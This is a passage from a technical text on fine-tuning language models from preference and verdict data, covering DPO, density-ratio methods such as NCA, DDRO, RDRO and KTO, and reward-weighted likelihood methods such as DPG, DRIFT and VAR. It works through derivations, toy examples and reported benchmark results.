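DPO needs two responses to the same prompt and a record of which one was preferred. Many systems collect simpler data, such as a user's thumbs up or down on a single answer, or whether a program passes a test suite. The data then form a pool of good responses with distribution $p^+(y\mid x)$ and a pool of bad responses with distribution $p^-(y\mid x)$, but individual good and bad responses are not paired. A classifier can still learn from such data by predicting which pool a response came from.

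### What a classifier between two pools learns

Mix $n^+$ good and $n^-$ bad responses to one prompt and draw one at random. Bayes' rule gives the chance that it is good, and two lines of algebra give the logit:

$$P(\text{good}\mid y)=\frac{n^+p^+(y)}{n^+p^+(y)+n^-p^-(y)}$$

$$\frac{P(\text{good}\mid y)}{P(\text{bad}\mid y)}=\frac{n^+p^+(y)}{n^-p^-(y)}$$

$$\log\frac{P(\text{good}\mid y)}{P(\text{bad}\mid y)}=\log\frac{p^+(y)}{p^-(y)}+\log\frac{n^+}{n^-}$$

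The true probability minimises the expected logistic loss, so the best classifier has this logit. The logit is the log-ratio of the two densities plus a constant that depends on the pool sizes. The classifier learns it without estimating either density. Statisticians call this density-ratio estimation.

Knowing one of the densities is then enough to work out the other. Gutmann and Hyvärinen's noise-contrastive estimation uses this to fit models with an unknown normalising constant. It draws noise from a known distribution, trains a classifier to tell data from noise, and adds the log-density of the noise to the logit. The reference model is a convenient noise distribution because its probabilities are known. The classifier's logit can then be the log-ratio $T_\theta(y)=\log\big(\pi_\theta(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big)$, which is the implicit reward at $\beta=1$.

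The same ratio explains when pools give Bradley–Terry preferences. Suppose someone draws $y^+$ from $p^+$ and, independently, $y^-$ from $p^-$, and records the first as the winner. Among records that compare $y$ with $y'$, the share that $y$ wins is

$$\frac{p^+(y)\,p^-(y')}{p^+(y)\,p^-(y')+p^+(y')\,p^-(y)}=\sigma\!\left(\log\frac{p^+(y)}{p^-(y)}-\log\frac{p^+(y')}{p^-(y')}\right)$$

Pukdee and colleagues prove from this that independently drawn good and bad responses always give Bradley–Terry preferences, with reward $\log(p^+/p^-)$. They also prove a converse, that for any Bradley–Terry preferences, some pair of independent pools would produce the same ones. The independence condition holds by design when a developer generates good and bad responses with two separate models, but not when the developer makes each good response by editing a bad one.

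For a given reward, the developer can choose $p^-$ freely and set $p^+$ proportional to $p^-\exp(r)$. The choice of $p^-$ affects how fast the model learns. In synthetic tests by Pukdee and colleagues, bad responses concentrated at either extreme of the reward scale left the comparisons poorly connected. Optimising $p^-$ for connectivity improved accuracy only when the reward gaps were large.

### Treating pairs as pools

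Paired data are often split into winners and losers so that a method for pools can use them. Suppose that both responses in each toy pair come from the reference model and that annotators follow Bradley–Terry. A response with win rate $w(y)$ against the reference model then has density $2\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)w(y)$ among the winners and $2\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)(1-w(y))$ among the losers. (A pair that contains the same response twice puts one copy in each pool.)

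| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Winners, $p^+$ | 0.247 | 0.305 | 0.279 | 0.168 |
| Losers, $p^-$ | 0.553 | 0.295 | 0.121 | 0.032 |
| $\log(p^+/p^-)$ | −0.80 | 0.03 | 0.84 | 1.67 |

The recovered reward steps are 0.84, 0.81 and 0.83, where the true steps are all 1. Splitting the pairs discards each response's opponent, so the classifier learns the log-odds of beating an average opponent. This shrinks the gaps unless every opponent has the same reward. The theorem does not apply because the winner and loser in a pair are not independent. A beats D in 0.38% of the original records, while independent draws from the two pools would make A the winner and D the loser 0.78% of the time.

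With the compressed rewards, the exponential tilt at $\beta=1$ gives D a probability of 0.358, compared with 0.427 under $\pi^*$. Real verdicts on single responses do not compress the rewards if the chance of a good verdict is $\sigma(r)$. The odds of a good verdict are then $e^r$, so differences in $\log(p^+/p^-)$ between responses equal the reward gaps exactly.

However, recovering the reward is a different aim from fitting the good pool. A logistic classifier with logit $\beta T_\theta(y)-\delta$, where $\delta$ is a free constant for each prompt, has its optimum at $\pi_{\text{ref}}(p^+/p^-)^{1/\beta}$. This equals $\pi^*$ when $\log(p^+/p^-)$ equals the reward. Other methods target $p^+$ itself. When the pools come from logistic verdicts on reference samples, $p^+$ is the weaker target found earlier by conditioning on a good verdict.

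### Responses with scores: InfoNCA and NCA

Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards*, apply noise-contrastive estimation to sets of $K$ responses with numerical scores $r_i$. Imagine that one response in the set came from $\pi^*$ and the rest from the reference model. The chance that it was response $i$ is proportional to $\pi^*(y_i)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i)$, and therefore to $\exp(r_i/\alpha)$, where $\alpha$ is a temperature. $Z$ cancels. The first of their two methods, InfoNCA, trains the policy to reproduce these chances:

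$$-\sum_{i=1}^{K}q_i\log\frac{\exp\big(\beta T_\theta(y_i)\big)}{\sum_j\exp\big(\beta T_\theta(y_j)\big)},\qquad q_i=\frac{\exp(r_i/\alpha)}{\sum_j\exp(r_j/\alpha)}$$

The loss on any set is lowest when the two lists of probabilities agree, so its target is $\pi^*$ with $\alpha\beta$ as the strength of the KL penalty. For a set that contains only D and A, $\alpha=1$ gives labels of 0.953 and 0.047, and the loss equals DPO's loss averaged over many annotators. As $\alpha$ goes to zero, the label of the higher-scoring response goes to 1 and the loss becomes DPO's loss on a single pair. The KL penalty $\alpha\beta$ also goes to zero, so if the higher-scoring response always wins, the target always produces the highest-scoring response.

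The second method, NCA, classifies one response at a time as coming from $\pi^*$ or from the reference model:

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{K}\Big[q_i\log\sigma\big(\beta T_\theta(y_i)\big)+\tfrac1K\log\sigma\big(-\beta T_\theta(y_i)\big)\Big]$$

Lowering $T_\theta$ by the same amount for both responses in a pair doesn't change the DPO loss, so both can lose probability to texts outside the dataset. It does change the NCA loss, because each $T_\theta$ has its own sigmoid. With the exact $Z$ and $\beta=1$, the optimum is $T_\theta=r/\alpha-\log Z$. For the best response, this value can't be negative, because the highest value of $\exp(r/\alpha)$ is at least the average, $Z$. The best response therefore ends up at least as probable as it was under the reference model.

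In practice NCA estimates $Z$ from the same $K$ responses, which shifts the optimum so that $\exp(\beta T_\theta(y))$ equals $K$ times the average label that $y$ receives. For two reference samples with $\alpha=\beta=1$, this is $2w(y)$, so the policy converges to the winners' distribution $p^+$. The policy gives D probability 0.168 with $K=2$ and 0.252 with $K=4$, and approaches 0.427 only as $K$ grows. InfoNCA does not have this bias.

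Chen and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on UltraFeedback, which has four scored responses per prompt. On MT-Bench, InfoNCA scored 7.63, NCA 7.52 and DPO 7.34. Giving DPO all six possible pairs per prompt raised its score only to 7.38. The difference between NCA and DPO was larger on reasoning data that came only as pairs, where NCA raised the average over eight benchmarks from 24.5 to 35.7 and DPO raised it to 25.5. With a larger model, NCA raised the average from 56.3 to 57.9, while DPO reduced it to 50.1. NCA increased the probability of preferred responses, and DPO decreased it.

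A recent test on speech supports part of this. In *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?*, Vu, Zhao and Wang (2026) trained a speech model to prefer real recordings to its own output. At $\beta=0.1$, the recordings became more probable under NCA and less probable under DPO. Reducing $\beta$ to 0.01 raised DPO's word error rate from 4.6% to 29.8%, while NCA's stayed below 3.8%. In the paper's other settings, though, intelligibility could get worse as the recordings became more probable, or improve as they became less probable, so a rising likelihood is weak evidence that a model has improved.

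### Fitting the good pool directly

Higuchi and Suzuki (2025), in *Direct Density Ratio Optimization*, make $p^+$ the explicit goal. This avoids DPO's Bradley–Terry assumption. Their method, DDRO, assumes that the reference model wrote the responses and that people mark the same share $t$ of them as good for every prompt:

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}=t\,p^++(1-t)\,p^-$$

If the policy stands in for $p^+$, the bad pool must follow $(\pi_{\text{ref}}-t\,\pi_\theta)/(1-t)$. One network thus defines both densities, and training fits their ratio by minimising a Bregman divergence, which measures the gap between a convex function and its tangent. With the logistic choice of function and $t=1/2$, the loss is, up to a constant,

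$$-\mathbb E_{p^+}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y)\big]-\mathbb E_{p^-}\big[\log\big(2\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)-\pi_\theta(y)\big)\big]$$

The first term is supervised fine-tuning on the good responses. The second makes the bad responses likely under what remains of the reference model, but its gradient grows without limit as the policy's probability for a bad response approaches twice the reference probability. For a 500-token answer, reaching that point takes an average increase in log-probability of only 0.0014 nats per token over the reference.

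Higuchi and Suzuki saw spikes in the gradient and wrapped each loss term in a log-sigmoid to suppress them. The wrapped loss has a different optimum. When each response is treated separately, it drives any ratio $p^-/p^+$ above 2 to infinity and any ratio below 1/2 to zero. Their proof that the policy converges to $p^+$ therefore does not cover the loss they trained with. In experiments on four models with 1.4 to 7 billion parameters, the wrapped loss matched or beat KTO (described below) on four of five benchmarks. It also performed about as well as DPO on pairs they had split.

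Takahashi, Iwata and colleagues (2026), in *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment*, keep the mixture assumption but fit $p^+/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a ratio that can't exceed $1/t$. Their method, RDRO, is noise-contrastive estimation with the two pools together serving as samples from the reference model. The loss on each response is

$$\text{good: }(1+t)\log\big(1+e^{T_\theta}\big)-T_\theta,\qquad\text{bad: }(1-t)\log\big(1+e^{T_\theta}\big)$$

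The weight on a response's gradient always lies between −1 and 1. For a good response, the weight reaches zero when the policy's probability is $1/t$ times the reference probability, so the loss limits drift without a separate KL penalty. With $t=1/2$ and one good and one bad response, the loss matches the pairwise NCA loss at $\beta=1$ term by term, which also has $p^+$ as its target.

The consistency claim is correct under its assumptions, but the limit is $p^+$ rather than $\pi^*$. On the toy pairs, both density-ratio methods would converge to an average reward of 1.37, compared with 1.0 for the reference model and 2.08 for $\pi^*$. The finite-sample bounds are also of little use for text. DDRO's bound contains a factor of $1/m^2$, which is very large for text because $m$ is the probability of the rarest response in the good pool. RDRO's bound removes that factor, but both bounds limit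 only the squared differences between probabilities of whole texts, which are tiny even for a bad model.

Takahashi and colleagues compared the methods by length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval. One dataset has a single labelled response per prompt. The other consists of preference pairs split into separate responses, but DPO received the pairs intact.

| Model | KTO, single | DDRO, single | RDRO, single | KTO, split | DDRO, split | RDRO, split | DPO, pairs |
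|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 5.2 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 5.3 | 5.2 | 5.3 | 7.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 7.9 | 7.9 | 8.9 | 8.2 | 8.5 | 8.8 | 12.4 |
| Llama 3 3B | 9.9 | 12.1 | 12.6 | 12.8 | 12.5 | 12.7 | 10.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 9.3 | 15.7 | 17.3 | 13.9 | 17.3 | 17.1 | 16.0 |

RDRO's advantage appears mainly when training on single responses, and its advantage over DDRO is small. Keeping the responses in pairs helped the Qwen models considerably but didn't help the Llama models. The responses came largely from other language models, which violates the mixture assumption. In that case, the RDRO loss fits $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ to $P(\text{good}\mid y)/t$. This is still a sensible goal because, up to normalisation, it amounts to conditioning the reference model on the response being judged good.

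### KTO

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, start from Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point. The method's name stands for Kahneman–Tversky optimisation. Its loss is

$$\text{good: }\lambda_D\big[1-\sigma\big(\beta(T_\theta-z_0)\big)\big],\qquad\text{bad: }\lambda_U\big[1-\sigma\big(\beta(z_0-T_\theta)\big)\big]$$

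The reference point $z_0$ is the KL divergence of the policy from the reference model. Estimating it by sampling from the policy would be slow, so the implementation pairs each prompt in a batch with another prompt's response and averages the log-ratios. It sets the average to zero if it is negative. This estimate is biased, and no gradient passes through it.

*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) describes KTO, applied to a binary classifier, as logistic regression with damping. The loss uses $\sigma$ where logistic regression uses $\log\sigma$, so the gradient vanishes on very hard examples as well as very easy ones. For a good response with $\beta(T_\theta-z_0)=-3$, logistic regression weights the gradient by 0.953 and KTO by 0.045. Ethayarajh and colleagues see this as protection against wrong labels, but they acknowledge that KTO may also ignore hard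 examples that are correctly labelled.

The damping also changes the target. KTO learns which pool is denser at each response, but not by how much, so it fits neither $\pi^*$ nor $p^+$. With $z_0$ held fixed, a response's average loss is linear in $\sigma$, so it has no minimum at a finite log-ratio. Training raises the log-ratio indefinitely if $\lambda_Dn^+p^+$ exceeds $\lambda_Un^-p^-$, and lowers it indefinitely otherwise. On the toy pools with balanced weights, it raises B, C and D, even though B is only slightly more common among winners than among losers. The recommended setting keeps $\lambda_Dn^+/(\lambda_Un^-)$ between 1 and 1.5, so the value of $p^+/p^-$ above which training raises a response is 1 or slightly lower.

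KTO nevertheless works well in practice. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with KTO on UltraFeedback pairs split into pools scored 53.5% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 40.0% with DPO. Replacing $\sigma$ with $\log\sigma$ reduced KTO's score to 42.5%, so the damping accounts for much of the gain on this benchmark. With the original $\sigma$, KTO still scored 50.0% when trained on only one response per prompt. In another test, KTO outperformed DPO after Ethayarajh and colleagues discarded 90% of the good responses and raised $\lambda_D$ to compensate. They call their splitting of pairs a "naive assumption" and expect a better way of converting pairs to improve results.

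They also recommend a learning rate of $5\times10^{-6}$. Takahashi and colleagues trained every method at a tenth of that rate, so their table may understate what KTO can do.

One theoretical argument for KTO is weaker than it seems because Ethayarajh and colleagues compare a KTO update with DPO's optimum. The KTO update raises the majority's choice relative to the minority's, while DPO's optimum can still rank the minority's choice higher. But DPO's average update from the reference model also favours the majority's choice.

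### Density ratios on intact pairs

Density-ratio estimation can also keep the pairs and the target $\pi^*$. Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution*, fit the odds that a recorded loser would beat the winner. For a win by D over A, the true value is 0.047/0.953, or 0.05. The policy's estimate is $R_\theta=\exp(-\beta h_\theta)$, where $h_\theta$ is DPO's log-ratio gap, and the loss for a convex function $F$ is

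$$F'(R_\theta)R_\theta-F(R_\theta)-F'(1/R_\theta)$$

The true odds do not appear in the loss because swapping winner and loser turns $R_\theta$ into $1/R_\theta$, so an average over observed records can replace the unknown term. One choice of $F$ gives DPO, and any other strictly convex, smooth $F$ gives a loss with the same optimum. The hinge, squared and exponential losses on DPO's margin do not share this optimum. The exponential loss recovers only half of each reward gap, but adding a linear term gives $e^{-\beta h_\theta}-\beta h_\theta$, which belongs to this family and recovers the full gap.

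The ideal optimum is the same, so any difference in results must come from finite data, limited models or imperfect optimisation. $F$ matters under these conditions because it sets the weight on each pair. On dialogue with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, members of the family had higher win rates and more variety than DPO. Kim and colleagues reached a 55.9% length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model.

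### Using the model's own outputs as the bad pool

Some datasets contain only good answers. Guo and colleagues supply the contrast by sampling from the base model $\pi_0$, sometimes with an added instruction to be unhelpful. Their discriminative fine-tuning (DFT) maximises $P_d$, the reference answer's share among all possible texts under the score $s_\theta$ and temperature $\tau$. They estimate the sum in its denominator from samples with importance weights:

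$$-s_\theta(y,x)+\tau\log\mathbb E_{y'\sim\pi_0}\left[\frac{\exp\big(s_\theta(y',x)/\tau\big)}{\pi_0(y'\mid x)}\right]$$

The logarithm of a noisy average is a biased estimate, so the algorithm keeps a running average for each prompt. Using only the current batch gave much worse results. If the score is the policy's log-probability, the target is proportional to $(p^+)^\tau$, where $p^+$ is now the distribution of reference answers. The base model supplies samples but does not affect this target.

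DFT2, a version that needs less compute, divides the log-probability by the response's length and drops the importance weights. The optimal score then becomes $\tau\log(p^+/\pi_0)$ plus a constant, so the choice of sampling model does affect the result. The gradient gives the most weight to lowering the scores of the sampled outputs that the policy scores highest.

Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN) uses the same kind of data with the DPO loss. If the losing responses come from the reference model, the theorem on independent pools gives a reward of $\log(p^+/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. The optimal policy at $\beta=1$ is then $p^+$, the same as for supervised fine-tuning.

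Guo and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral base model on UltraFeedback's winning responses. Supervised fine-tuning averaged 61.8 over seven benchmarks, SPIN 57.8, DFT 62.8 and DFT2 62.6. Supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO on the full pairs averaged 63.0. On AlpacaEval 2, both versions of DFT did worse than DPO, though their answers were shorter. On mathematics data, DFT scored 79.2% on GSM8K, compared with 77.7% for a model that others had trained by supervised fine-tuning. The gains over supervised fine-tuning are modest, and the UltraFeedback experiment still used preference information, since the winning responses were chosen by score. The method also assumes that the base model's samples are worse than the reference answers, and the loss pushes down the samples' probability even when they are equally good.

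## Fitting the target by weighted maximum likelihood

DPO and its relatives reach the target $\pi^*$ by classifying responses. The generative route is to imitate $\pi^*$ directly. If samples from $\pi^*$ were available, supervised fine-tuning on them would be enough, because maximum likelihood minimises the forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$. Sampling from $\pi^*$ is too expensive, but sampling from the reference model is easy, and multiplying and dividing by $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ turns an average over one into a weighted average over the other:

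$$\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi^*}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[w(x,y)\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big],\qquad w(x,y)=\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}=\frac{\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}{Z(x)}$$

The reference probability cancels in the weight, which leaves only the reward and $Z$ to compute. The code is the same as for supervised fine-tuning, except that it multiplies each token's loss by the weight of the response.

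| Response | Reference probability | Weight | Product, $\pi^*$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.213 | 0.085 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.578 | 0.173 |
| C | 0.2 | 1.572 | 0.314 |
| D | 0.1 | 4.272 | 0.427 |

A thousand reference samples contain about 400 copies of A and 100 of D. After weighting, the As count as 85 responses and the Ds as 427.

For a single prompt, $Z$ only rescales the learning rate, but with many prompts, omitting it weights each prompt in proportion to its own $Z$. Adding 1 to every reward on one prompt would then multiply that prompt's weight by 2.7 at $\beta=1$ and by 22,000 at $\beta=0.1$. Comparisons can't determine a constant added to every reward on a prompt, so without $Z$, which prompts dominate training would depend on arbitrary constants.

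The usual estimate of $Z$ is the average of $\exp(r/\beta)$ over the $K$ responses sampled for the prompt. This makes the weights in each group average exactly 1, and it has the same bias as NCA's estimate. With 16 samples, training moves the policy toward a probability of 0.376 for D instead of 0.427.

### Winners only, and rejection sampling

A simpler method is to fine-tune on the preferred response in each pair and discard the other. If both responses come from the reference model, a response's average weight is twice its win rate, so the weight is 0.62 for A and 1.68 for D. This average can't exceed 2, but matching $\pi^*$ requires a weight of 4.27 for D. The policy therefore converges to the distribution of preferred responses, where D has a probability of 0.168, and collecting more pairs of the same kind doesn't bring it closer to $\pi^*$.

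Keeping the best of a larger group helps, but it changes the shape of the distribution. The best of five reference samples is D 41% of the time, close to the target's 43%. It is C 42% of the time, compared with the target's 31%, and A only 1% of the time, compared with 8.5%.

Rejection sampling can reproduce $\pi^*$ exactly. It keeps each response with probability $\exp((r-r_{\max})/\beta)$, where $r_{\max}$ is the highest possible reward. This replaces the weight with a random choice between 0 and 1. The kept responses follow $\pi^*$, so unweighted fine-tuning on them has the right target. However, the method discards 77% of the samples in the toy example, and the developer has to know $r_{\max}$. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Based Sequential Models* attributes the limited use of rejection sampling to this second requirement, which it states as the need for a reasonable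 upper bound on the ratio of target to sampling probability.

Developers more often use a fixed cut-off. For example, STaR, a self-training method that Mu and colleagues use as a baseline, fine-tunes only on solutions that a verifier accepts. Its target is therefore the reference model conditioned on the verifier accepting the solution.

### From robot control to controlled text

Mu and colleagues place exponential weights in a line of work that includes reward-weighted regression. Peters and Schaal proposed this method for robot control in 2007. It fits a policy to past actions by regression, giving more weight to actions that earned more reward. In 2016, Norouzi and colleagues added exponentiated rewards to maximum likelihood training for structured outputs such as sentences.

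Distributional policy gradients (DPG), the method that *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Based Sequential Models* introduced in 2019, can fit any target known only up to its normalising constant. Let $P$ be the unnormalised target and $q$ the model that supplies samples. Each update moves the parameters along

$$\frac{P(y)}{q(y)}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)$$

If $P=\pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(r/\beta)$ and $q$ is the reference model, the ratio $P/q$ is $\exp(r/\beta)$, the same weight as before without $Z$. DPG replaces $q$ with the current policy whenever the policy approximates the target better than $q$ does. In the 2019 experiments, small networks learned to generate 30-bit strings containing a particular pattern. After training on 500 examples, they produced the pattern about 280 times as often as the initial model did. DPG's cross-entropy was within 2% of that from rejection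 sampling followed by supervised training.

Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020) applied DPG to GPT-2 in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*. In their method, generation with distributional control (GDC), the developer specifies a property that the outputs should have, and the target is the distribution closest to the original model that has this property. The property can concern the outputs as a whole, such as the share of biographies that are about women. That share was 7.4% for their original model, and they asked for 50%. The target multiplies the probability of each biography of a woman by $e^{\lambda}$ before normalising, with $\lambda=\log(0.926/0.074)=2.53$. This is the usual exponential tilt, with a reward of 2.53 for a biography of a woman and $\beta=1$. Training raised the share to only about 36%, even though the developers could write down the target exactly.

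Khalifa and colleagues also tested 17 requirements on individual texts, such as containing a given word or sounding very positive. GDC produced more varied text than PPO with a KL penalty, but met the requirements slightly less often. When the requirement was very positive text, the PPO model generated the same sentence thanking readers for supporting journalism 4,418 times in 10,000 samples. However, the two methods had different targets, so we can't tell from this test how much of the difference comes from the direction of the KL divergence.

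Korbak, Elsahar and colleagues (2022), in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*, showed how the two approaches relate and that techniques from each can be used in the other. Korbak's doctoral thesis extends DPG to models that respond to a prompt, as in summarisation and code generation.

### Fitting one target by different divergences

Go and colleagues made the cleaner comparison. Their method, f-DPG, minimises any $f$-divergence between policy and target, using the gradient

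$$\nabla_\theta D_f(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi^*)=\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[f'\!\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi^*(y)}\right)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\right]$$

The negative of $f'$ acts as a reward. The table gives its value at the start of training in the toy example, when the policy equals the reference model. (The reverse KL row omits a constant that does not affect the average gradient.) The Jensen–Shannon divergence is symmetric and compares each distribution with the average of the two.

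| Divergence | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.21 | 0.58 | 1.57 | 4.27 |
| Reverse KL | −1.55 | −0.55 | 0.45 | 1.45 |
| Jensen–Shannon | −0.50 | −0.24 | 0.25 | 0.97 |

Across tasks, models trained on reverse KL generally satisfied the preference best and produced the least varied outputs, while those trained on forward KL showed the opposite pattern. Jensen–Shannon gave the best balance between satisfying the preference and keeping variety. More surprisingly, when the task was to include a particular word, the models trained on forward KL ended further from the target than the others, even when Go and colleagues measured the distance by forward KL.

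They suspect that noisy weights are the cause. The word "amusing" occurs in about 6 of every 100,000 texts from the original model. If the target allows only texts with that word, a sample that contains it has a weight of nearly 17,000 at the start, and every other sample has a weight of zero. Larger batches reduced the noise but didn't close the gap. Forward KL still lagged when the policy had the same architecture as the target, so limited capacity doesn't explain the result. The experiments used GPT-2 models with 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and in a sentiment task the ranking of the divergences held across that range. Whether the ranking holds for current models is an open question, but the mechanism doesn't depend on model size.

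### DRIFT

Mu and colleagues return to a fixed reference model and weight whole conversations. In their setting, a model attempts a mathematics problem and receives the message "Incorrect. Please think again." after each wrong answer, until it succeeds or has made five attempts. Online reinforcement learning generates new conversations for every update, which becomes slow as conversations get longer. Their method, DRIFT, generates all the conversations in advance and then runs weighted fine-tuning.

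Its theory treats the whole conversation as one response. The theorems lead from the exponential tilt and its link with reverse KL to the weighted likelihood above. A lemma justifies switching from reverse to forward KL for networks that can represent the target.

That switch is the only step that alters the objective. For networks that can't represent the target, Mu and colleagues prove that near the target the two divergences differ by at most a constant times the cube of the total variation distance (half the summed absolute differences in probability). This bound is of little use for text, because the proof works only within about half the smallest probability in the target's support, which is 0.043 in the toy example but vanishingly small for a conversation of several hundred tokens. The theorems therefore show that DRIFT and reinforcement learning share an ideal optimum, but experiments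 are needed to find out whether real models end up in similar places.

Each conversation $\tau$ has the return

$$R(\tau)=\gamma^{L-1}\,\mathbb 1[\text{solved}]-\lambda\Big(1-\frac{E}{L}\Big)$$

where $L$ is the number of attempts and $E$ the number of distinct answers among them. With $\gamma=0.9$, $\lambda=0.5$ and $\beta=0.1$, success at the first attempt gives $\exp(R/\beta)=22{,}026$. Success at the second gives 8,103 if the two answers differ. Five different wrong answers give 1, and the same wrong answer five times gives 0.02. DRIFT samples 16 conversations per problem and divides by their average, so a single first-attempt success among 15 failures has a weight of almost 16, and the failures have practically none. At this $\beta$, the method is close to rejection sampling with a preference for early success.

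DRIFT trains only on the last answer in each conversation, given everything before it. The exact objective would apply the weight to every answer, including wrong ones that came before a success. A wrong first answer that the model corrects at the second attempt would count 37% as much as a right first answer. Mu and colleagues call training on only the last answer an approximation specific to this protocol. In a test on 500 problems, it gave higher accuracy and smoother training than using every turn.

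The shortcut also filters the data, because a wrong answer at any of the first four attempts is never the last answer. At those attempts, the model therefore trains only on correct answers, whatever the weights. This explains why the unweighted version in the next table, which trains on the same last answers with every weight set to 1, improves so much on the original model. The scores are percentages of problems solved within five attempts, and UFO is the online reinforcement learning method.

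| Method | Qwen 2.5 3B, maths | Qwen 2.5 3B, all | Llama 3.1 8B, maths | Llama 3.1 8B, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 34.8 | 46.4 | 32.3 | 48.1 |
| Unweighted | 46.7 | 54.9 | 36.2 | 50.0 |
| STaR, two attempts | 43.4 | 55.1 | 37.0 | 52.5 |
| UFO | 48.5 | 60.2 | 39.9 | 56.1 |
| DRIFT | 49.5 | 60.5 | 41.2 | 55.6 |

The weights add 5.6 points to the overall average for both models, which brings DRIFT level with online reinforcement learning. The mathematics scores are better evidence because the other three benchmarks are multiple choice, and a model that never repeats an answer will get every four-option question right within five attempts. Mu and colleagues saw UFO guess by elimination this way. Their own penalty for repeated answers accounts for 2.5 points of DRIFT's average on the Qwen model.

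As the number of turns grew, UFO's total GPU time rose steeply, while DRIFT's stayed close to that of supervised fine-tuning, even including the time to generate conversations. The drawback is that weighting can't recover a solution that the reference model never produced. Generating new conversations halfway through training raised the Qwen average from 60.5 to 61.2. Using DRIFT for the first half of training and UFO for the second raised it to 62.5, so the two methods may work better together than either alone.

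### Variational alignment with re-weighting

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RLHF in an SFT Way*, derive the same weighted likelihood for single answers and call it variational alignment with re-weighting (VAR). They have only one response per prompt, so they estimate $Z$ from the responses to the other prompts in a batch of $B=8$:

$$\hat Z(x_i)=\frac1B\sum_{j=1}^{B}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_j\mid x_i)\,\exp\big(r(x_i,y_j)/\beta\big)$$

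The published formula for $\hat Z$ would be proportional to $Z$ if the responses in a batch were spread uniformly over all possible texts, as the paper assumes. But a response to one prompt has almost no chance of being generated for another. If the responses are of similar length, the prompt's own response therefore dominates the sum, and the weight $\exp(r/\beta)/\hat Z$ becomes roughly $B/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid x_i)$. The reward cancels, and for a 100-token response the weight can easily exceed $10^{40}$, so the formula is not a usable estimate of $Z$. Training was stable in practice, which suggests that the code computes less extreme weights.

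The data also came from existing datasets, not from the reference model. Weighting samples from another source $\mu$ by $\exp(r/\beta)$ leads to a policy proportional to $\mu\exp(r/\beta)$. This policy may work well, but it isn't the optimum of the KL-regularised objective.

How VAR compares with DPO depends on the model from which training starts. Starting from pretrained Llama models, VAR's average reward was 2.6 to 11.8 points higher than DPO's. After supervised fine-tuning, where developers normally apply DPO, the difference ranged from −0.5 to 4.9 points. The reward model that scored the outputs also supplied VAR's training weights, which gives VAR an advantage. GPT-4's judgements avoid this problem, and they also favoured VAR when training started from instruction-tuned Llama models. The 8-billion-parameter model trained with VAR beat the dataset's preferred answers 71% of the time,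 compared with 49% for the one trained with DPO.

VAR had a slightly lower reward than GRPO on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model (67.3 against 68.2) and a slightly higher one on a Llama model of the same size (61.5 against 60.3). Each pass through the data took about 40 minutes with VAR and about three hours with GRPO. VAR computes its rewards before training begins, so the total time saving is probably smaller.

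On four tests of knowledge, mathematics, coding and reasoning, VAR raised the average of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 61.8 to 68.4, although its score on school mathematics fell from 86.1 to 74.3. DPO lowered the average to 57.4. There was no comparison with unweighted fine-tuning on the same responses, so we can't tell from these results how much the weights contribute. Changing $B$ from 2 to 8 moved the average by less than a point, and so did estimating $Z$ from real reference samples.

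### Positive weights and poor responses

The exponential weights are always positive, so every sampled response, even a bad one, pushes its own probability up. A's probability falls in the toy example only because the upward push on C and D is stronger and the probabilities must add to one. This works on average but can fail on a small sample. With four reference samples for the prompt, D is missing 66% of the time, and fitting those samples then drives its probability towards zero. In 10% of cases, the sample contains either four As or three As and one B, and the fit makes A more probable than it was under the reference model.

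Estimating $Z$ from the group makes this worse. Suppose the reference model solves a problem 10% of the time, the reward is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and $\beta=0.1$. The true $Z$ is about 2,200, so a failure should have a weight of 0.0005. But a group of 16 samples has a 19% chance of containing no successes, in which case each failure gets a weight of 1 and the model trains on it as if it were a good answer. In DRIFT's data, every answer was wrong in 5.8% of groups with 16 samples and 11.5% of groups with four.

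Du and colleagues see positive weights as an advantage. With a fixed negative weight, lowering a response's log-probability reduces the loss, and since log-probability has no lower limit, the loss has no minimum. With positive weights the loss can't fall below zero. Korbak and colleagues get negative weights without this problem by sampling from the current policy and subtracting $Z$ from DPG's ratio. Dividing the result by $Z$ gives a weight of $\pi^*/\pi_\theta-1$, which is −0.79 for A and 3.27 for D at the start of training. The weight is negative only while the policy produces a response more often than the target does, so it stops pushing the response's probability down once the two agree.

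## Importance weights for samples from the current policy

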